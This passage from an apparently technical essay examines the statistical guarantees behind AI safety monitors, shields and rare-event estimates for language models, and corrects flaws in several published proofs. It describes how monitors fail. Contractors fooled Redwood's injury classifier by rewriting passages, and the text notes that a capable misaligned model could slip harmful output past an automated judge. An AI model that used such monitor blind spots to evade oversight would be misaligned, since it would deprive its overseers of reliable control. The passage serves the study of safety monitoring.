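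For the cart, 1,500 simulations are then enough to certify an ε of about 2.7% per step. Reaching 1% takes about 4,100 simulations, compared with 1.1 million under the corrected VC bound. The VC bound is looser because it also covers boxes that leave out some of the simulated states, while the boxes used here always contain all of them.

Neither figure applies to the shield that Li and Bastani tested. To save time, they computed the boxes once from a fixed starting state and reused them everywhere, which they acknowledge breaks the guarantee. They report a safety probability of 1.0 in all three test environments. With 150 runs in each, the rule of three supports a failure probability of at most 2%. This is good evidence for the shield, but it doesn't depend on the theorem.

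### Conformal prediction and its average coverage

Conformal prediction calibrates a monitor after training. It outputs a set of possible answers that contains the true answer with a probability the designer chooses, say 90%. The designer first defines a score for how badly an answer fits a case, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gives to that answer. The designer then computes the score of the true answer in each of, say, 99 calibration cases and takes the 90th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new case, the set consists of every answer whose score does not exceed the cutoff.

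This works however accurate the network is, as long as the new case and the 99 calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Independent cases from one distribution are exchangeable, but calibration cases from last year's warehouse layout or an earlier policy generally are not exchangeable with today's cases.

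For the robot, the set can contain "safe", "dangerous" or both, and a cautious shield would let an action through only if the set contains "safe" alone. Suppose the sets contain the truth 99% of the time. This coverage is an average over all the robot's proposals, and only 2% of them are dangerous. The 1% of errors could therefore all be dangerous proposals labelled "safe", which would make the miss rate 50%.

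The remedy is to calibrate on dangerous cases alone. The engineers can set the alarm threshold just low enough to flag all n of them. The monitor then misses a new dangerous case only if its danger score is lower than the scores of all n calibration cases, and the probability of this is at most 1/(n + 1). With 19,999 cases, that limit is 0.005%, the miss rate required for the robot. This is a third of the number of cases required under the rule of three.

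Fewer cases are enough here because the guarantee is weaker. The 0.005% is now also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, and for about 37% of those sets, the resulting threshold has a miss rate above 0.005%. Calibrating on 60,000 cases reduces this share to 5%, again by the rule of three. Farid and colleagues observed the same effect when they applied conformal prediction to their simple example with a target error of 5%. The average error met the target, but many individual predictors exceeded it. They call reducing the share of bad predictors non-trivial, though for a single threshold like the robot's, more calibration cases are enough.

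Even when a monitor is calibrated on dangerous cases, its miss rate is an average over different kinds of danger. If glass partitions make up 1% of those cases, a monitor with a 1% miss rate could miss every glass partition and catch everything else.

### What ordinary test cases leave out

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to build a monitor that almost never misses (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model continued short story excerpts by one sentence. A classifier blocked any continuation in which a character seemed to be injured, and the model then tried again. The threshold was so low, an injury score of about 0.2%, that the classifier also blocked around a quarter of harmless continuations, but human raters found the remaining ones about as good as unfiltered text.

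Of 100,033 ordinary continuations, 2,447 contained an injury, and the first version of the classifier missed two of them. That is a miss rate of 0.08%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.26%. Ziegler and colleagues separately estimated how often an injury would get through in use, because a prompt that invites violence causes many rejections, and each new attempt is another chance for a miss. Their estimate was about 3 in 100,000, but they warned that their error bars were probably too narrow, since a few misses on such prompts would raise the figure substantially.

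Contractors then looked for misses by rewriting injurious passages until the classifier failed to flag them, using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. They succeeded every 13 minutes on average. In one such passage, a character is told to look at his injured hand, and the continuation reveals that it is his only one. After the classifier was trained on thousands of such examples, the contractors needed 26 minutes on average. On the ordinary cases, the classifier again missed two of 2,447.

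The ordinary test could not detect an improvement that doubled the attackers' work, or show how easy the first version was to fool, because the story generator rarely writes the kind of sentence that the contractors composed. The classifiers were tiny by today's standards, and their scores are weak evidence about current monitors. But a limit on the miss rate from random sampling applies only to the distribution that the samples came from, however many there are, and anyone who deliberately searches for misses draws from a different distribution.

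### Estimating events too rare to sample

Even without an attacker, some failures are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the count is then almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Researchers have developed several other ways to estimate such small probabilities for language models, which may answer billions of queries a day. These methods estimate how often a model misbehaves, but they could also estimate how often a monitor misses misbehavior.

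One approach, from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), extrapolates from a set of test queries to a much larger set. It estimates the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer to each test query. Testing each query once would not be enough, because a query with a 1% chance of a harmful answer and one with a one-in-a-million chance may both get a harmless answer on the first try. The method converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries. Among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to predict how likely the most dangerous query in the larger set is to get a harmful answer.

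The method was tested on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been wrong by far more than a factor of ten.

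The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that the test set is large enough to show the shape of the tail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports forecasts for eleven language models on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For all eleven, the forecast was lower than the highest score that later occurred. Leaving a rare kind of input out of the test set tends to make forecasts too low, as leaving the glass partition out of a warehouse test would.

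Importance sampling makes a rare event more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. An answer that is 10,000 times as likely under the unsafe version therefore counts as one ten-thousandth of an answer.

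The estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling and took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could check the agreement only down to probabilities of about 10⁻⁴, because their comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per query and left out queries with no harmful answer among them. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an exact 95% interval of 0.048% to 0.18% (their footnote misprints the upper end as 0.018%). Some of their estimates are as low as 10⁻¹², which is too low to check this way.

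A low estimate for one query is also weak evidence about similar queries. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several ways to estimate how often a particular word fragment would be a very small language model's top prediction for a random input. They could check the estimates because earlier researchers had run more than 4 billion inputs to measure the true frequencies, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁹, that many inputs produce only about four events, so the lowest reference values are noisy.

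Importance sampling over input texts often found no input that triggered the rarest events, so it estimated their probability as zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's method, a form of multilevel splitting, calculates a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, it splits an event with probability 10⁻⁶ into six successive stages that each have probability 1/10. Its estimates centred more closely on the true value but varied more, and some were far too low. For a safety bound, an estimator that overestimates is preferable to a more accurate one that sometimes underestimates, and Parulekar and Liu also find that the ranking reverses when underestimates carry a heavy penalty. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts related techniques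 from statistical physics.

Developers can also simulate deployment before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which the new model responds in realistic conversation contexts. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 comparisons involving three versions of GPT-5. When OpenAI used the older WildChat conversations instead, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that the method cannot reliably detect behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

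These methods can point to dangers that ordinary tests would miss, and an error factor of ten is impressive for events that nobody has observed. But they produce estimates, while an error premise requires an upper limit with a known confidence level. A designer who estimated the robot's miss rate at 0.0005% could argue that 0.005% is a safe assumption, but the theorem would then depend on that judgement.

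### When the labels are wrong

So far we have assumed that the test labels are correct. Suppose that 600 of the robot's 60,000 "dangerous" test cases are actually safe. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate passes about 570 of them, and each one counts as a miss. Even a monitor that never misses a real danger would then have a measured miss rate of nearly 1%, 190 times the permitted figure. Engineers would probably notice this kind of error, because they would inspect the misses.

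Dangerous cases labelled "safe" are harder to find because they drop out of the test. If the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, the measured miss rate stays about right. But people and monitors may miss the same things. Suppose the monitor catches 990 of 1,000 dangerous photographs, and the other 10 show a glass partition that both the monitor and the labellers miss. The test then includes only the 990, so it shows no misses and gives an upper limit of 0.3%, although the true miss rate is 1%.

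Automated judges create the same problem on a larger scale. Angell and colleagues use a language model to classify answers as harmful, and they warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that the judge fails to detect. Importance sampling cannot correct for this, because it estimates only how often the judge would label an answer harmful.

Ziegler and colleagues labelled their data with unusual care. Two people labelled each of the 100,033 ordinary continuations, and a more trusted auditor settled the 391 disagreements. If labelling errors were independent and equally likely on every text, each labeller would have been wrong about 0.2% of the time, and both would have been wrong on fewer than one continuation in the set. But the labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the contractors' adversarial examples, so their errors cluster on difficult texts, where the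 classifier is also more likely to fail.

The reported miss rate is based on only two known misses, so a few undetected ones would change it. If the labellers and the classifier had both missed the same five injuries, the true rate would be 3.5 times the reported one. About 74,000 continuations had passed the classifier and been labelled harmless. Auditors would have had to recheck about 33,000 of these to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five.

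## What is guaranteed when the monitor predicts danger with a learned world model?

A classifier judges a proposed action directly. A shield can also try the action out first in a world model, a learned model that predicts what state follows an action. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield of this kind and derived a condition on how accurate the world model has to be. For the warehouse robot, it would work like this:

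1. The policy proposes an action, such as turning into an aisle.
2. Starting from the robot's current state, the world model simulates the turn and what follows, n steps in all. The policy chooses the later actions.
3. The shield repeats the simulation N times. The futures differ because the model is random, as the real warehouse is. In some of them a person steps out from behind a shelf.
4. The shield counts the share of futures that contain an unsafe state. If the share is low enough, the robot turns. If not, the backup policy takes over.

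"Low enough" means below the permitted risk by a margin that allows for error. In their experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli permitted a 10% risk and used a margin of 9 percentage points, so an action passed only if at most 1% of the simulated futures were unsafe.

If the margin covers the error, a pass means the policy would reach an unsafe state within n steps with probability at most 10%. Like any fixed threshold, this doesn't bound the risk of a whole run. The theorem also doesn't cover the backup policy, which in this system is another neural network trained inside the world model.

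### Sampling error and model error

The share of simulated futures that are unsafe can differ from the true risk because the shield ran too few simulations or because the world model is wrong.

More simulation reduces the sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, the share among N futures is within

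> √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of the risk in the world model. Quadrupling N halves this error.

No amount of simulation reduces the model error. Suppose that in every state, the model's distribution over next states is within *a* of the true one in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. We can then link the real system to the simulation by coupling. If two distributions are within *a* of each other, we can draw one state from each so that the two states differ with probability at most *a*, while each draw on its own still follows its own distribution.

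The real system and the simulation start in the same state, and their next states are drawn in this linked way. While they are in the same state, they separate at each step with probability at most a. By the union bound, they separate within n steps with probability at most na. If they never separate, their runs are identical, so both contain an unsafe state or neither does. The true risk and the risk in the model therefore differ by at most na. Such results are called simulation lemmas.

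Altogether, with probability at least 1 − δ,

> error in the estimated risk ≤ na + √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

To keep the total within a margin e, we can give half of e to each term. This requires

> a ≤ e/(2n) and N ≥ (2/e²) ln(2/δ).

The published theorem has the same N but requires only a ≤ e/n, which allows twice as much model error. Model error alone can then use up nearly the whole margin, and the conditions guarantee a total error of at most 1.5e instead of e.

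The mistake is in the appendix proof, which derives a model error of na/2. The proof compares the states of the two systems at a randomly chosen moment, but the shield's guarantee depends on whether a run is unsafe at any point. Suppose the real robot has a probability a of colliding at each step, after which it stays where it is, and the world model leaves out collisions entirely. After n steps, a share of nearly na of the real runs contain a collision, but at a random moment only about half of those collisions have happened. For e = 0.1 and n = 15, the published condition permits a = 0.67%. The model then underestimates the risk by 9.5 percentage points, compared with the 5 points derived in the proof.

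The theorem is easy to repair. A sequel for continuous state spaces, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024), requires the Kullback-Leibler divergence to be at most e²/(2n²) in every state. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most e/(2n), as the coupling argument requires.

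### Cheap simulations and expensive experience

For a margin of e = 0.1, a look-ahead of n = 15 steps and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 740 simulated futures, which a graphics processor can run in parallel at every decision. The condition on the model is much harder to meet, because the model's predictions must be within 0.33% of the truth in every state.

The 2023 paper includes a theorem on how much experience this takes when the model is simply a table of counts. The table estimates the probability that an action leads from one state to another by the share of times it did so. For a given state, the theorem asks that each action the policy is likely to choose there has been tried at least

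> (|S|²/a²) ln(2|A||S|/δ)

times, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and the published a = e/n, that is about 2.2 billion tries of each action in a single state. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would need seven years for one action in one state. The corrected a = e/(2n) quadruples the figure.

The requirement is so large because the proof requires each of the 100 next-state probabilities to be estimated to within a/100. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that in a grid world, where an action can lead to only 4 next states, 4 can replace |S|. This reduces the requirement to about 2.3 million tries. They also note that the model may need to be accurate only in states that matter for safety. That is plausible, but a designer would have to know which states those are.

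### Atari games with an unmeasured model

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five Atari games, using DreamerV3 instead of a table. DreamerV3 is a neural world model that learns from images and predicts in a compressed internal representation. The shield simulated 512 futures of 15 steps each, and safety critics, which are learned estimates of future danger, extended the look-ahead to 30 steps.

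With 512 futures and a margin of 9 points, the sampling formula gives only 75% confidence per check, but the formula is pessimistic here. An action passes if at most 5 of the 512 futures are unsafe, and the exact binomial interval then puts the risk in the model at no more than about 2%, with 95% confidence. This leaves 8 of the permitted 10 points for model error. Spread over 30 steps, that allows an a of only about 0.26%, even if the critics make no errors.

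Goodall and Belardinelli report no measurement of a. They prove that the divergence between predicted and actual states is at most the divergence between predicted and actual internal representations, and note that DreamerV3's training reduces the latter. But DreamerV3 uses free bits, which in its standard settings stops penalising that divergence once it is below 1 nat (the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural). For e = 0.1 and n = 15, the condition in the 2024 paper limits the divergence to 0.000022 nats, about 45,000 times smaller than that threshold. The actual divergence may be well below 1 nat, and part of it may concern image details irrelevant to safety, but without a measurement nobody can tell whether the premise holds even approximately.

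The theorem also leaves out errors in labeling simulated states. During play, the environment labels each state as safe or unsafe, using labels that earlier researchers defined for these games. Simulated states come with no labels, so the shield relies on a part of the network called the cost head, which learns to predict them. If the cost head is wrong about a simulated state with probability at most c, then by the union bound this adds at most nc to the error. The paper doesn't report a value for c either.

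The shield reduced the number of violations in all five games:

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 |

These totals cover 10 million interactions from one training run per game, including early training, when the world model had learned very little. The reduction in Kung-Fu Master is impressive, but in the racing game Enduro, two ordinary agents without a shield crashed less often than the shielded one.

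The 2024 experiments moved to Safety Gym, a set of simulated driving tasks with hazards. The policy and the shield often worked against each other, with the policy repeatedly steering towards a hazard and the shield braking. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also penalised the policy for predicted danger. In the simplest task, the shield with the most basic of these penalties had about 9,400 violations in a million frames, compared with 25,000 for a method that used penalties alone. The main results include returns and violations but no estimate of the divergence that the theorem limits. As in the Atari games, the environment supplied the labels and a cost head learned to predict them.

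### RECREG and the whole run

RECREG, the risk-budget system described earlier, can use a learned model to predict risk, which it then compares with each step's allowance. It simulates taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy instead of the task policy.

For a check to be right, Proposition 3 of the paper requires the model to be within e/n of the truth in total variation distance and the shield to subtract e from the allowance before comparing the model's risk with it. Goodall and Belardinelli prove this with the same halving step as in 2023. That step does no harm if the shield calculates the model's risk exactly, which is feasible for a small table, because there is no sampling error and the model's error can take up the whole margin. If the shield simulates futures instead, the model must again be within e/(2n) of the truth.

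The number of visits Theorem 2 requires grows in proportion to |S| instead of |S|². The proof bounds the error of the whole next-state distribution at once, which gives a tighter bound because the estimated probabilities are very unlikely to all be off by the maximum. In the example with 100 states and 4 actions, the formula in the proof gives about 3.5 million visits per state-action pair, about 600 times fewer than before, and this covers all states simultaneously. With 400 pairs, that is still 1.4 billion decisions, or more than four years for the robot.

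RECREG looks only n steps ahead but guarantees safety forever, so it must also assume that if an action's risk of ever leading to failure reaches the allowance, its risk within n steps does too. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance, which is bound to hit an obstacle within a limited time. Slow dangers can violate this assumption. A backup policy that fails with probability 1 in 100,000 at every step will certainly fail eventually, but its risk over 30 steps is only 0.03%. With an allowance of 1%, the shield would have to look about 1,000 steps ahead to detect the danger. The number of visits grows with the square of the look-ahead, so going from 15 steps to 1,000 multiplies it by more than 4,000.

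In an endless run, the allowances eventually shrink below any fixed margin, so the margin e has to shrink with them. With a total budget of 10%, the allowance at the hundredth step is about 0.0006%, and the formula then requires nearly a quadrillion visits for each combination of action and state.

The confidence level shrinks as well. Theorem 2 assigns each step a probability δ_t that the check is unreliable and guarantees the result with probability 1 minus the sum of these. If δ_t is 1% at every step, the guaranteed probability falls to zero after 100 steps. Part of this sum is unnecessary because, as in the earlier guarantees, the probability of a bad dataset counts only once while the model stays fixed. An unlucky batch of simulated futures can occur at any step, so those probabilities do add up, but simulating more futures reduces them. If δ_t shrinks in the same way as the allowances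 and totals 5%, a margin of 0.1 requires about 840 futures at the first step and 4,500 at the ten-thousandth. Exact calculation avoids this source of error because it doesn't use simulated futures.

### How RECREG performed

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the version with a learned table on nine small tasks. In each, they set a target for the share of episodes without a violation and averaged the last 100 training episodes over ten repetitions. Five tasks met the target on average, and four fell short:

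| Task | Target | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Crossing V2 | 99% | 98.5% ± 1.2 |
| Colour Bomb V2 | 99% | 98.6% ± 0.4 |
| Colour Bomb V2, second safety rule | 99% | 96.7% ± 0.5 |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 98.4% ± 0.5 |

The first of these shortfalls could easily be chance, but the third could not, because its failure rate was more than three times the permitted rate. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the deviations mainly to larger state spaces, which are harder to explore and estimate. This explanation fits the theorem, but the results don't include the distance between the learned and true probabilities. That distance would have been easy to calculate in Mini Pacman, because another version of RECREG used the true probabilities in the same task.

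That version also shows how much the learned model reduces performance. With the true probabilities, RECREG kept 99.7% of Mini Pacman episodes safe and earned an average return of 0.995. With the learned table, the shield was so restrictive that the average return fell to 0.063, yet the shield still missed the safety target.

The table below compares results with DreamerV3 as the world model. The middle column shows results for the older approximate model-based shield, and the rates are averages over five repetitions.

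| Task | Violation rate without shield | Older shield | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, first safety rule | 0.053% | 0.042% | 0.044% |
| Seaquest, second safety rule | 0.179% | 0.020% | 0.025% |
| Safety Gym, PointGoal1 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Safety Gym, PointGoal2 | 18.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Safety Gym, CarGoal1 | 8.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

RECREG was about as safe as the older shield and earned higher returns in all five tasks. It earned more than the agent without a shield in Seaquest, but less in the Safety Gym tasks, including less than half as much in two of them.

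None of these figures comes with a guarantee. The allowance was 1% at each step of a 1,000-step Safety Gym episode, so the allowances add up to 1,000% and the bound is vacuous. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that treating the allowance as a setting to tune gives up the guarantee. They also list a margin of 1 percentage point and a δ_t of 1%, for which their formula requires about 106,000 simulated futures per decision, but they used 512.

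Sampling 512 futures would have been enough to control the sampling error if the shield allowed an action only when none of them was unsafe. The exact binomial interval would then limit the risk under the world model to 0.9% with 99% confidence. As printed, the algorithm subtracts no margin and accepts up to five unsafe futures, which raises the limit to 2.6%.

The model error is the larger gap, and the DreamerV3 experiments, like those with the older shield, don't measure it. The labels again depend on the designers, who write the safety rule. A small automaton tracks whether the agent has broken the rule, and a cost head learns to predict violations in simulated futures.

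### Models that carry their own margin of error

A neural world model like DreamerV3 provides no bound on its own error. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates its error by predicting both a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance is larger where the model has seen few similar cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to predict the motion of simple simulated machines.

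The shield calculates an ellipsoid around the predicted state at each future step instead of simulating random futures. Each ellipsoid should contain the true state with high probability. The first step uses the proposed action and the later ones use the backup controller. The action passes if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and the last one also lies inside an invariant set, a region where the backup controller can keep the machine forever.

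Because the shield doesn't sample, it can work with very small risks. At each decision, a shield that relied on simulation would need about 30,000 simulated futures without a failure to show that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. The theorem adds up the risks permitted at each step, so over 1,000 steps at 1 in 10,000 each, the machine stays safe with probability at least 90%.

In all ten test environments, the trained agents had an observed safety probability of 100%, compared with guaranteed minimums of 90% to 99%. (The table's caption gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step, but the minimums of 98% for 200 steps and 90% for 1,000 steps correspond to 1 in 10,000.)

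However, the ellipsoids are too small for the stated guarantee. The algorithm sets their size with the formula for a single variable, which gives a radius of 3.72 standard deviations at a risk of 1 in 10,000. For the cart with a pole, which has four state variables, an ellipsoid of that size contains only 99.2% of a Gaussian distribution. Containing 99.99% would require a radius of about 4.85 standard deviations, and covering several future steps at once would require a larger one. A state outside the ellipsoid isn't necessarily unsafe, so the true risk may still be far below 0.8%. But the printed minimums don't follow from the check as described.

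The error premise mainly requires that the Gaussian process be well calibrated, meaning that its stated variance limits its actual error, and that the predicted states be approximately Gaussian. Goodall tested whether the predicted states were approximately Gaussian and found that they broadly were in most environments. Calibration depends on regularity assumptions about the machine's dynamics, much like SafeOpt's guarantee. The models were evidently poorly calibrated early in training, which led to temporary violations.

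The labels of unsafe states are given here, because the designer describes the safe region with boxes and other simple shapes. The designer also has to supply the backup controller and its invariant set, which is a strong requirement for a complicated machine. With the hopping robot Hopper, the shield overrode the policy at every step, so although the robot stayed safe throughout, the experiment tested only the backup controller.

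Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, took a related approach four years earlier. Their shield approximates a learned model by a linear formula with an error term, assumes the worst possible error at each step, and works backwards to find which actions are safe. In their example, a car travels at 0.9 with a speed limit of 1. At each step, its speed changes by 0.1 times the chosen acceleration plus an unknown error of up to 0.01. To stay within the limit for two steps, the accelerations a₀ and a₁ must satisfy

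> 0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

If the policy proposes a₀ = 1, the shield reduces it to 0.9, and the car has to brake slightly at the next step. The allowance for error grows with each step, as na does. By the tenth step, it uses up the whole gap between 0.9 and 1, so the car could not gain any speed overall.

The designer again specifies the unsafe states. The shield calculates the error term by analysing how far the linear formula can depart from the learned model. The error term does not include how far the learned model departs from the real environment, which also affects the actual car's safety.

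### When the truth only has to be plausible

All these methods need one model that is accurate enough. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a monitor with many theories of how the world works. The true theory only has to be among them and have enough prior weight, which is its probability before the monitor receives any data.

Each theory assigns a probability to every possible observation and a probability of harm to every proposed action. After each observation, the monitor applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

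The true theory can lose weight through bad luck, but it is unlikely to lose very much. In its simplest form, the argument uses the ratio w/w_t, where w is the prior weight of the true theory and w_t its weight after t observations. The ratio starts at 1. If the true theory generates the data, then whatever has happened so far, the expected value of the ratio after the next observation is no higher than its current value. Ville's inequality applies to any non-negative quantity with this property, and limits the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value to δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

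> w_t ≥ δw at every time t.

The monitor can therefore discard every theory whose weight is below δw. It takes the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts for the proposed action, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. With confidence 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds this maximum. A single δ covers an endless run, so the confidence doesn't eventually fall to zero as it does in RECREG's Theorem 2, but the risks of the permitted actions still add up.

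The argument holds even if the agent hasn't visited every state millions of times. If the robot has never been in a certain aisle, theories that disagree about the aisle all keep their weight, and the monitor uses the most pessimistic of them. This makes the monitor cautious. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 0.001 and δ is 0.01. The monitor must then keep every theory with a weight of at least 0.00001, and there could be up to 100,000 of them. A single theory with a weight of 0.00002 that predicts a collision is enough to stop the robot.

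The error premise is now the value of w, which nobody can measure without knowing which theory is true. If the designer assumes 0.001 and the real value is 0.000001, the monitor may discard the true theory while the designer believes the bound still holds. If the true theory is not on the list, w is zero and there is no bound. This is a serious concern for a real warehouse, because every theory a computer can handle is probably a simplification.

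Bengio and colleagues take the definition of harm as given. They ran their experiments on a small simulated bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The experiments used no neural world model, so they could not measure the error of one. In a realistic setting, a neural network would have to approximate the weights and search for the most pessimistic plausible theory. The bound has no term for the error of that approximation.

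## What is guaranteed when the monitor is a learned safety critic?

A shield with a world model simulates hundreds of futures at every decision. A safety critic replaces these simulations with a single estimate of the total cost that will follow an action. *Safety Modulation* (2025) defines this total as the expected sum of future costs, discounted by a factor γ per step. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the warehouse robot's run, the critic estimates the probability of a collision, with later collisions counting for less.

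### How a critic's errors feed on themselves

Engineers could train a critic by running the robot to the end many times from every state and averaging the costs. That would take far too long, so critics usually learn from their own later estimates. After each step, training moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards

> c + γQ(s′, a′),

where c is the cost just observed and Q(s′, a′) is the critic's current estimate for the next state and action. A perfect critic would match this target on average in every state, a condition known as the Bellman equation.

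If the estimate for the next state is too low, the target is too low as well, and the error spreads back to the states that lead there. If every update adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the errors build up to 0.001 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.001/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 for γ = 0.99.

The critic's errors also tend to be underestimates of cost, which is the dangerous direction. An algorithm that looks for the safest behaviour trains the critic towards a target that uses the lowest cost estimate among the next actions. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 1, and the critic independently rates each at 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The lower of the two ratings averages 0.95. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the critics' estimates in two widely used algorithms with average costs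 over 1,000 episodes, and found the estimates consistently and significantly too low. The paper's remedy, which adds a cost in states that resemble earlier unsafe ones, brought the average error close to zero.

An error of this kind does more harm in a cost critic than in a reward critic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly. A cost critic's estimate has to be accurate, because the shield compares it with a limit.

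### ProSh: a risk budget and a mixed policy

The shield described earlier that attaches a risk allowance to each state needs known transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, use a critic instead. Their method, ProSh, adds a running budget x to the state, which is roughly the expected discounted cost that the agent may still incur. The critic estimates the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve after each action. Leaving aside a factor of γ, a step works like this:

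1. The policy proposes a probability for each action and an allowance y to go with it. If y is below the critic's estimate for that action, the shield raises it to the estimate.
2. The shield averages the allowances. If the average fits within the budget, the policy's proposal stands.
3. If the average is too high, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the average down to the budget.
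4. If even that action exceeds the budget, the shield takes it anyway, because nothing better is available.

Suppose the budget is 0.5, the policy proposes an action with an estimated cost of 1, and the safest action has an estimated cost of 0.2. The shield then chooses the safest action with probability 62.5%, since 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. A classic shield would always block the riskier action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give an example in which the best policy within the budget takes such an action exactly half the time.

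After the action, the budget becomes

> x′ = y − Q(s, a) + γ × (lowest estimate in the new state).

The budget therefore rises if the robot lands in a more dangerous state than expected and falls if it lands in a safer one. If the critic is exact, the cost just incurred and the new budget add up to y on average.

Let D be the critic's largest error over all states and actions. Theorem 1 states that, whatever the policy proposes,

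> expected discounted cost ≤ x₀ + 2D/(1 − γ),

provided the starting budget x₀ covers the critic's lowest estimate in the starting state.

The bound comes from adding up the possible error at each step. For an exact critic, Q(s, a) equals the immediate cost plus γ times the average, over next states, of the lowest estimate there. If every estimate may be off by up to D, the two sides can differ by up to D + γD, which is less than 2D. The agent can therefore exceed its allowance by at most 2D per step on average, and the shield keeps the average allowance within the budget. The excess at step t is weighted by γ^t, so the total excess is at most 2D(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2D/(1 − γ). The appendix turns this argument into an induction over the number of steps.

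The paper gives several versions of this slack. Theorem 4 has 2γD/(1 − γ), a summary of the theory has D/(1 − γ), and a later remark has γD/(1 − γ). The figures below use Theorem 1. The appendix's proof of that theorem has the same slack but divides the starting budget by γ.

A small example shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. In a world with one state and two actions, one action costs nothing and the other costs 0.1 each time. The critic rates both at 0.05, so D = 0.05. Both ratings are within a budget of 0.05, so the shield lets the policy take the costly action forever. For γ = 0.99, the discounted cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, or 200 times the budget. Theorem 1 allows 10.05, while the summary and the remark would cap the cost at about 5. Training would soon correct such a simple mistake, but the guarantee is supposed to hold throughout training.

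At γ = 0.99, a critic error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which equals the entire cost limit in four of ProSh's six experiments. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which doubles the addition to 20. Keeping it below 10 at that γ requires the critic's worst error to be below 0.025. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, discounted costs can reach 200, so this error is one part in 8,000 of their range.

If the only cost is 1 at failure, the total discounted cost is at most 1. At γ = 0.99, a critic error of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound, which makes it vacuous. To keep the slack below 1%, the critic's error would have to be below 0.00005 in every state.

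### ProSh in six simulated tasks

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with three training runs per task. In the two running tasks, the robot incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. In the others, a simple robot or a car has to stay inside boundaries or avoid hazards.

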